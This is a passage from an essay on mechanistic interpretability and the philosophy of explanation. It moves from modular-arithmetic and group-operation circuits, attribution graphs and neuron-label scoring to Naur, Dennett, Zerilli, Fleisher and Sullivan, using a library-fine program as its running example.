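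*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a more abstract description that covers both. The description adapts the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A set of numbers shares each remainder, and only 10 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues argue that each hidden unit similarly responds to a set of possible answers that lie close together on its circle. Units with different frequencies respond to different sets, and the right answer is the one with the most support overall.

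On this account, a unit's activity means something like "the answer is probably in this set", whereas on the rotation account it contributes to the cosine of an angle. Both can be true of the same unit. The abstract account also predicts that a network needs a number of frequencies roughly proportional to the logarithm of the modulus, and results from networks trained with many different moduli fit this prediction well. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to versions of a search program that store their data differently. This analogy is a good reason to call them one algorithm when comparing networks, but versions that store their data differently are still different programs.

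### When multiplication looks messy

Whether researchers find a network's variables can also depend on the mathematics they use to analyze it. Networks can learn to multiply modulo a prime as well as add. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that a network trained to multiply used all the frequencies about equally, and did not try to describe its full procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent disorder to the choice of waves used in the analysis.

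Multiplication becomes addition when the numbers are written as powers of one of them. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat, so 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 6 by 5, we add the exponents and get 8, which is 2 on a six-hour clock, and 3² is 2. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 6 × 5 = 30, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7. The network also multiplies by adding exponents on a clock. If researchers arrange the numbers by exponent before looking for waves, a few frequencies stand out and the units fall into clear groups.

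Both groups of researchers had the same access to the weights, but the earlier group lacked a way of arranging the inputs that would make the pattern visible. Its failure to find a simple procedure was therefore poor evidence that the network didn't have one.

### Matrices and cosets

Addition and multiplication modulo a prime are both group operations. A group is a set of operations that we can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five cards. Doing one rearrangement after another is also a rearrangement, but the order matters, unlike in addition. Researchers have trained networks to take two rearrangements, a and b, and output ab, the result of doing b and then a.

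Chughtai and colleagues (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that these networks generalise the rotation procedure. Mathematicians can represent each element of a group by a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, the network would score each answer c by

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For the cards, we can use five-by-five matrices that simply move each card to its new position. The trace then counts the cards that end up where they started after we do b, then a, and undo c. If c is the right answer, all five do. If it is wrong, at most three do, because no rearrangement moves only one card.

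Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied very similar networks and interpreted their units differently. One coset, for example, is the set of all rearrangements that move card 3 to the top. The product ab is in this set exactly when b puts card 3 in the position that a moves to the top. A unit can check this by comparing two quantities, so the network does not have to multiply matrices. According to McCracken and colleagues, this result refuted the claim that networks use the matrix procedure for groups in general.

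The two readings are closer than this makes them sound. In the matrices that move cards, one entry is 1 if card 3 goes to the top and 0 otherwise, so that entry records whether the rearrangement belongs to the coset. A state that varies with this entry is therefore evidence for both readings. They differ mainly about the wiring, that is, whether the network computes later states by multiplying matrices or by checking positions.

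*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) tests an explanation of a network by using it to prove how accurate the network is, rather than by judging how well a formula seems to fit. For a network for five cards, we can prove the accuracy without understanding the network by running all 14,400 pairs of inputs. If we do understand it, we should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with less computation, by using the network's structure to deal with many pairs at once. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation misses, so it guarantees a lower accuracy.

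Their own explanation combined elements of both readings. In it, the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors among themselves. They used it to guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, with about a third of the computation needed to run every pair. They could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

This is much more demanding than showing that a formula explains most of the variance. It still tests wiring rather than meaning, because two descriptions that justify the same steps in a proof will give the same guarantee even if they assign different meanings to the states. A weak guarantee is also hard to interpret, because the other 55% of networks may work differently or the proof may have been too crude for them. McCracken and colleagues later suggested that their sets of nearby answers include cosets as a special case and that one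 abstract procedure might cover all groups, but they tested the idea only on modular addition and left the rest as a conjecture.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Nobody has a theory this exact of what a language model should compute. In 2025, Anthropic published attribution graphs for its models, which show how internal states contribute to one answer. In the best-known example, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". In the graph, an arrow goes from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "Texas" to "say Austin". A separate path leads from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". Another arrow goes directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut as well as working out the state.

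To make such a graph, the researchers first train a substitute for the model's hidden units that resembles a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they hold the model's attention fixed, calculate how much each active feature directly adds to each later one, and draw these contributions as arrows. People name the features separately, by reading the passages of text in which each is most active and deciding what the passages have in common. They also group features that seem similar. The arrow into "say Austin" would have the same strength if its source were labelled "the American Southwest" or not labelled at all.

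The substitute also makes mistakes. Wherever its output differs from the model's, the researchers add a correction, called an error term, which appears in the graph as a separate node. These nodes have arrows leading out but none leading in, and nobody can say what they stand for. Without the corrections, the largest substitute in Anthropic's companion paper on the method chose the same next word as the original model for only about half of the prompts. So an arrow describes the corrected substitute exactly on one prompt, but the original model may work differently.

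The researchers tested this by suppressing the "Texas" features in the original model and substituting features that had been active for a similar prompt about a city in California. The model answered "Sacramento". This supports the arrow, because changing the features changed the answer, and the label, because the new answer was the one the label predicts. But it doesn't show that the new features mean California in general. The result would have been the same if they meant only "the place whose capital is Sacramento". To tell these meanings apart, researchers would have to use the same features in questions about something other than capitals.

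Anthropic's researchers say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published were among the successes. The Dallas graph is therefore good evidence that a model can work out an intermediate step internally, but it is little help in estimating how often researchers could explain an answer this way.

### Scoring a written label

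People can read too much into a few passages, so researchers have looked for ways to score labels. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write a label for each of the 307,200 hidden units in an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used only the label to predict how active the unit would be for each word of new text. The score measured how closely these predictions followed the real activity, with 1 meaning that the two rose and fell exactly together. Just over 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or more.

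Even those labels did badly on other tests. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether each unit in a sample of those with the best-scoring labels was active for the things its label mentioned and inactive for other things. The labels averaged about 0.6 on a scale that combines both kinds of error, where 1 is perfect. They also swapped a unit's activity between inputs to see whether the model behaved as if the labelled property had changed, and found little or no such effect.

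So a label can score at least 0.8 for predicting activity and be almost useless for predicting the effect of an intervention. This may be because a single unit does very little in a model where many units carry similar information, or because what activates a state differs from what the state does. For example, a feature that is active for text about Texas might make the model more likely to output "Austin", so the label "Texas" would describe its causes well but not its effects. Anthropic partly allows for this by giving some features in its graphs labels like "say Austin". Conversely, Paulo and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found features whose effects people could make sense of even though labels based on the inputs had scored poorly.

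A single "interpretability" score would hide the difference between the two tests. In Williams and colleagues' terms, both take the vehicle as given and examine its content, but one measures what the state responds to and the other measures how the model uses it. Philosophers similarly disagree about whether a frog's detector represents what triggers it or what the rest of the frog uses it for.

### States that a model can put into words

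A more recent method starts from the effects of internal states. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal states that Anthropic's Claude models could report if asked. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which a few thoughts at a time become available for speech and reasoning, while most processing goes on without them. The researchers take no position on whether the models experience anything.

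They assign content with a calculation. For each layer $\ell$ of a model, they work out

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at that layer for the word at position t, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the last layer, for the same word or a later one. The fraction measures how a small change in the first would affect the second. It is averaged over positions in a thousand ordinary texts, because a state might lead to a word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. Combining this average with the weights that turn the last layer into scores for words gives one direction for every word in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model, on average, more likely to output "spider" now or later.

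The method avoids one source of wishful labelling because nobody has to interpret examples. But it relies on English to get from wiring to meaning, since the calculation connects a state with the word "spider", which already means something to English speakers.

These directions are connected to a model's output by construction, but the model may also use them for other things. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the direction for "spider" is active in its middle layers even though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped only the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, the answer became 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 questions with an unstated middle step. The answer changed to the predicted one in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

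These swaps might have worked because the direction for "ant" already contained some "6". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network's layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the answer. This evidence is also less open to the problem that Sutter and colleagues found with flexible translations, because the researchers calculated the directions from ordinary text and did not train them to make swaps succeed.

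An answer of 6 fits both an ant and a beetle, and "Sacramento" likewise doesn't establish what the California features mean. The evidence from countries was stronger. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the same way in several prompts, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Few interpretations other than China would predict all three answers. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, swaps produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Perhaps the model calculates with small numbers in some other way, or uses different directions for those words.

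Reading a state and changing it gave different results here too. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and then did one of several tasks. "Spanish" was active in all of them, but replacing it with "French" affected only some:

| Task | Result after the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | "French" |
| Name a famous author who wrote in that language | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
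| Continue the passage | Still fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Still notices an inserted French sentence |

The results were similar for eight passages. Anyone who only read the activations could have concluded that the model used "Spanish" to continue the passage. The model must use information about the language to continue it, but apparently gets that information from other states.

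Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much of a model's information about a middle step lies along their directions. They averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied the same unstated thing, such as China, and split the average into the part their directions could describe and the remainder. The first part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when they also kept the first part from changing in later layers. A description that captured most of the variance could therefore have missed most of what mattered for these questions.

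The method finds little that people can interpret in roughly the first third of the layers, and its basic form covers only concepts that are single units in the model's vocabulary. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* sets out to reproduce a small example on an open model.

It also misses variables that a model uses but doesn't put into words. When Claude continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, so it must have tracked their length. But no number appeared among the active words, and swapping numbers didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked Claude how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer.

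## What it is to understand a program

Someone could know what every variable in a program stands for and how each affects the others, and still be unable to work on the program competently. In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) describes a similar case among professional programmers. A team he calls group A had written a compiler for one programming language, and it worked very well. Group B had to write a compiler for a slightly larger language on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's. Under a contract between the teams, group B received the annotated program text, full documentation, much written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

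Group B sent its plans for the additions to group A for review. In several major cases, group B had proposed patches that would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the design, instead of using facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length. Members of group A saw this instantly and could suggest simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. With their help, group B built the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in the same organisation later took it over without guidance from group A. About ten years on, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but many unrelated additions had made it entirely ineffective.

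Naur also describes a program of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The producer's fault-finders had worked on it full time since its design. They relied on what they knew and on the annotated program text, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help. The programmers who ran particular installations had documentation and full guidance, but regularly ran into problems that the fault-finders could easily solve.

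Naur says that group A had a theory of the compiler. He takes this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person with a theory can do certain things and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them. Someone who has the theory of a program can:

1. explain how the program relates to the world, by saying what each part of it corresponds to and where, if anywhere, it deals with a given fact;
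2. explain why each part is the way it is;
3. respond constructively when someone wants the program changed.

The first ability is mostly knowledge of content. The third depends on noticing that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and Naur thinks that such resemblances, like those between faces, can't be reduced to rules. He concludes that a theory can't be written down, but his cases don't show this. Group B may have read the documentation badly, and a document can teach people to see a resemblance without stating a rule for it, as a book of photographs does.

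### Programs whose authors have gone

In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it still runs and produces useful results. This shows when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur calls it "strictly impossible" for a new team to revive the theory from the documentation alone, but he also says that revival is costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original programmers'. The two remarks are consistent if he means that a new team cannot recover the original theory but might build another that fits the program text. He would rather the new team discard the program text and solve the problem afresh.

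A trained network never had authors in this sense. Its developers have a theory of the training program, but none of them ever had a theory of what the weights do. Researchers who study the network are building its first theory, so they needn't worry about departing from an original one, but they also have no group A to tell them when they have missed the point. They usually can't follow Naur's advice to start again either, because people train networks largely for tasks they don't know how to program by hand. A particular weight has its value because training reached that value while reducing errors, which is a cause rather than the kind of reason Naur expected a programmer to give.

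### Four tests on one program

Naur's list is about what a person can do, and some philosophers define understanding in a similar way. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, proposes that someone understands why a thing happened if she accepts an explanation of it and can make use of the causal information it contains. He offers this as one sufficient condition, and adds that understanding comes in degrees. We can try out the idea on a short program:

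```
n = q - p
if n > 21:  f = (n - 21) * 20
else:       f = 0
if f > 500: f = 500
```

Suppose a library uses this program to work out fines. The variable p is the day the library lent a book, and q is the day it got the book back, both counted from 1 January. The variable n is the number of days in between, and f is the fine in pence. Readers can keep a book for 21 days. After that they pay 20p a day, up to £5.

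A librarian may know that the program works out fines without knowing how. Someone who has never heard of the library can trace a run (Creel's run transparency) and find that if p is 100 and q is 130, then n is 30 and f is 180. Both may still not know why the program is built as it is. The first condition is there because a book returned after 10 days would otherwise produce a fine of −220, meaning the library would owe the reader £2.20. This explanation needs both the arithmetic and the fact that f is a fine. The £5 limit might be there because the library didn't want to charge more than the price of a paperback, but nothing in the program records this reason.

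**Predicting a new case.** The wiring is enough if the question is only about numbers. To predict what a borrower will pay for a book taken out on 3 March and returned on 2 April, we also need to know how the program counts days and that f is in pence. Then we can work out that she will pay £1.80.

**Repairing a fault.** Suppose somebody mistypes the second line so that it subtracts 12 instead of 21. The fine now jumps from nothing after 21 days to £2 after 22. A programmer who knew only the wiring might find the jump suspicious, but it could be deliberate. Another library might lend books for 12 days and waive the fine for anyone no more than nine days late. So she has to know this library's rule to recognise the fault, and the wiring to find the line that causes it. If she had an earlier copy she knew was correct, she could restore it without knowing what any of the variables meant.

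**Adapting the program.** Suppose the library decides to let students keep books for 42 days. Someone who knows the theory of the program will replace 21 with 42 for students in both places. Someone else might notice that 21 extra days are worth £4.20 and add a line at the end that takes £4.20 off a student's fine, with a minimum of zero.

| Days a student keeps the book | Fine with the patch | Correct fine |
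|---|---|---|
| 30 | £0 | £0 |
| 44 | £0.40 | £0.40 |
| 47 | £0.80 | £1.00 |
| 60 | £0.80 | £3.60 |

The patch works for up to 46 days. After that, the £5 limit interferes, so no student ever pays more than 80p. Group B's proposals seem to have been patches of this kind, although Naur objected to the damage to the design, which a patch can cause even when every output is right. To adapt the program well, a person needs both the meaning, to know that 21 is the length of a loan, and the wiring, to see what else a change will affect.

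Understanding a program includes being able to tell when its output is wrong. Suppose a reader borrows a library book on 16 December, day 350 of the year, and returns it on 20 January. The program subtracts 350 from 20, gets −330, and charges £0, although the book is 14 days late and the fine should be £2.80. Every line has run as written, so a programmer who knows only the wiring cannot identify the error, but a librarian who has never seen the program can, because she knows the rule and what the zero means.

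These results would also hold for a network trained on the library's records, except that nobody could simply read off where it stored the 21. The tests are also easier to pass for a four-line program, because a person can hold all of it in mind. Naur was writing about programs that nobody can hold entirely in mind without long practice.

### Stances and reasons

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its physical makeup. From the design stance, we ignore most of the physics and consider what each part is for. Dennett remarked that nobody would use fundamental physics to predict what a chainsaw will do if they had a diagram of its moving parts. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent and ask what it should do given its beliefs and desires.

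In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) explains the intentional stance with Dennett's favourite example, a chess computer. We assume that it wants to win and knows the rules and the position. We then rank its 20 or 30 legal moves from best to worst and expect it to choose one of the top four or so. Working through its millions of lines of code would give a more accurate prediction but take enormously longer. With the intentional stance, we can attribute content to the computer, such as a belief that the queen is in danger, without locating that belief in the machine. We also assume that the computer chooses well, so the stance is little use for predicting a blunder caused by a bug, and it adds nothing for a program as simple as the library's.

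Zerilli thinks that we can usually explain a network's decisions in the same way when we want to judge whether they are justified. Part of his argument is that networks now make decisions in place of people, whose brains are at least as opaque. If a council bans tall buildings, we ask what considerations weighed with most of the councillors, without examining their brains. They might say that they wanted to protect the parks. Such an explanation is short enough to understand, and others can check it by seeing whether it predicts what the council does next. Zerilli claims only that something in networks can play the same part in our predictions as beliefs do, not that networks literally have beliefs.

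One of Zerilli's examples comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who used LIME to examine a network that distinguished wolves from huskies. The network relied on snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs had snow behind them. Zerilli describes the network's reason as a belief that snow indicates a wolf. Anyone can see that this is a bad reason without knowing anything about the network's weights. Similarly, a prisoner who learned that a program had rated him dangerous because of his Hispanic heritage could challenge the decision on that basis alone.

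Prediction alone isn't enough for Zerilli, since someone could predict a network perfectly by running a copy of it and be no closer to knowing why it did anything. He also accepts that engineers need design-level explanations to repair malfunctions. His comparison with people is weaker where he assumes that networks have no hidden motives. He was writing about supervised classifiers, and that assumption may not hold for every later system.

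### Intelligible but unfaithful

A reason can be easy to understand without being what produced the decision. Zerilli discusses a program that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. An explanation that cited race might predict the program's scores accurately, even though race isn't an input. He calls this explanation somewhat misleading but valuable, because it draws attention to a real correlation. But it fails Woodward's test for causes, because a prisoner who changed only the race on his form would get the same score.

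Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, made a general objection of this kind in 2021. They argued that methods which explain a network by means of a second, simpler model give only "ersatz understanding". Fleisher sets out what he considers the best version of the objection:

1. The simpler model computes a different function from the network.
2. It is also imperfectly accurate, i.e. it sometimes gives different outputs.
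3. An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. So these methods don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

He accepts the first two steps, because if a simple model reproduced the network's outputs perfectly, nobody would need the network. He rejects the third because scientists often learn from idealised models, which are deliberately inaccurate. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they didn't interact. The van der Waals equation accounts for their interactions and is more accurate, but a student who learns the simpler law still understands something new about gases.

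Fleisher's other main example is food sharing among vampire bats, which have to feed every night. When a bat fails to find food, others regurgitate blood for it. Biologists have explained how this habit could evolve by modelling it as a repeated game between two bats, in which each does better in the long run by returning favours. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions are far from true, but they remove the effects of chance and make it easier to see why sharing benefits the bats.

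Fleisher argues that LIME's models are idealised in the same way. They are simple, they show which features make no important difference (in pictures, by greying them out), and they focus on small changes to the input, which are often changes a person could make.

In the library's program, a local explanation of the fine for a book kept for 30 days would be that each day adds 20p. This is true for small changes, and the reader could use it to work out what she would have saved by returning the book earlier that week. But for a book kept for 60 days, the fine is already at its limit, so returning the book a few days earlier or later would make no difference. In a local explanation, the number of days would therefore appear unimportant, although the fine depends on nothing else, and a reader who asked why she owed £5 would learn nothing from it.

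Fleisher is right that inaccuracy doesn't by itself prevent understanding. But physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law, one of his examples, stops working, while someone who uses LIME can check only how well the simple model matches the network near one input, not how far away it would still hold. Fleisher concedes that different methods often disagree about which features were most important for the same decision, and that successful uses may be rare for now. He claims only that there is no objection in principle, which seems correct, but people still have to check each explanation against the network.

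### The link between a model and the world

People sometimes want to use a program to understand something else, such as a disease or a city. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that "link uncertainty" mainly limits this kind of understanding. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the program to the thing it is about.

Her simplest case is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregated neighbourhoods. Two kinds of coin sit on a board, and a coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated. The model shows how mild preferences could produce segregation, but not that they do in any real city. Showing that required evidence about why people move, and some limited evidence appeared about twenty years later. It did not require knowing more about how a computer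 ran the model, which Schelling first designed for a checkerboard.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

| Network | Evidence that links it to the world | What people can learn through it |
|---|---|---|
| Detects melanoma from photographs of skin | Strong, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer | Why a particular mole needs a biopsy |
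| Predicts 78 medical conditions from patients' records | Mixed | That such predictions are possible, and which correlations to investigate |
| Guesses from dating-site photographs whether people describe themselves as gay | Very weak as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape both faces and orientation | Almost nothing about the origins of orientation |

The second network did surprisingly badly at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had a test doesn't distinguish the patients who will develop it. Sullivan thinks this suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions instead of disease. The third network was right up to 91% of the time when choosing between two men, but it relied partly on grooming and on how people pose for profile pictures, which have nothing to do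 with hormones before birth.

These comparisons support Sullivan's claim that the link matters. They give weaker support to her claim that opacity doesn't matter, because all three networks are equally opaque, so comparing them can't show what effect opacity has. Researchers also have to know roughly what a network responds to before they can look for the right evidence. Sullivan accepts that total ignorance of how a model works would prevent understanding, but she thinks developers know enough from how they trained it and from methods such as heatmaps. She also grants that hidden details can stop people from understanding the model itself, so she and Naur don't disagree.

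Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, replies that Sullivan has misidentified the obstacle. In her view, networks are already well grounded in data, but scientists don't know the causal mechanisms behind the correlations that the networks find. This fits an example that Zerilli takes from Caruana and colleagues (2015), in which a system may find that patients with asthma recover better from pneumonia. The correlation is real, but probably arises because doctors treat these patients more aggressively. A doctor who knew exactly how the system used asthma, but not this reason, might send home the patients who most needed treatment. The dispute may be partly about terminology, since Sullivan asks for evidence that a model has found real causes and not proxies, and so could call this link uncertainty too.

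In a later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan gives knowledge of a model's inner workings a larger role. She argues that when a mistake would do more harm, people need both stronger evidence from outside the model and more transparency about how it works.

Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, treats the networks that scientists use as highly idealised models of the world, whereas Fleisher treats a second model as an idealised model of the network. A patient who gets an explanation of her diagnosis from LIME relies on both models, so the explanation could be accurate about the network even when the network is wrong about her.

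### When two explanations conflict

The right explanation seems to depend on the question. Sullivan says this about Schelling's model, which needs one explanation if we ask how it works and another if we ask why a city is segregated. For Fleisher, whether a system is understandable depends on who has to understand it, and Zednik uses his four questions to assign different answers to different people. In the library example, "you brought the book back nine days late" and "the second line set f to 180" are both good explanations of the same fine.

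The objection to this pluralism is that it could excuse almost anything. If two methods identify different features as the main reason for refusing a loan, a pluralist might say that they answer different questions. Sometimes they do. For the book that someone kept for 60 days, one method might change the return date by two days and find no effect on the fine, while another might compare the fine with that for a book returned on time and find an effect of £5. These results no longer seem to conflict once we specify which change each method considered. But if people can choose the question after seeing the answer, they can defend any explanation as correct.

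A pluralist therefore needs a rule for real conflicts. One possible rule is that two explanations conflict if they predict different results for the same change to the same system. We can then make the change and see which is right. This rule would count against the explanation that cited race if that explanation implied that changing the race on the form would change the score. It would also allow idealised explanations, provided they state which cases they cover.

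The rule doesn't settle every dispute. Some explanations differ but predict the same results for every change that researchers know how to make, as when two algorithms fit a network equally well under interventions. Other disputes are about why a program is the way it is. If one librarian says that loans last 21 days because most people finish a book in that time, and another says that the library copied a neighbouring town, no experiment on the program will show who is right, though the minutes of an old meeting might. For a trained network, researchers have only the data and the training procedure, which may not favour one explanation over another.
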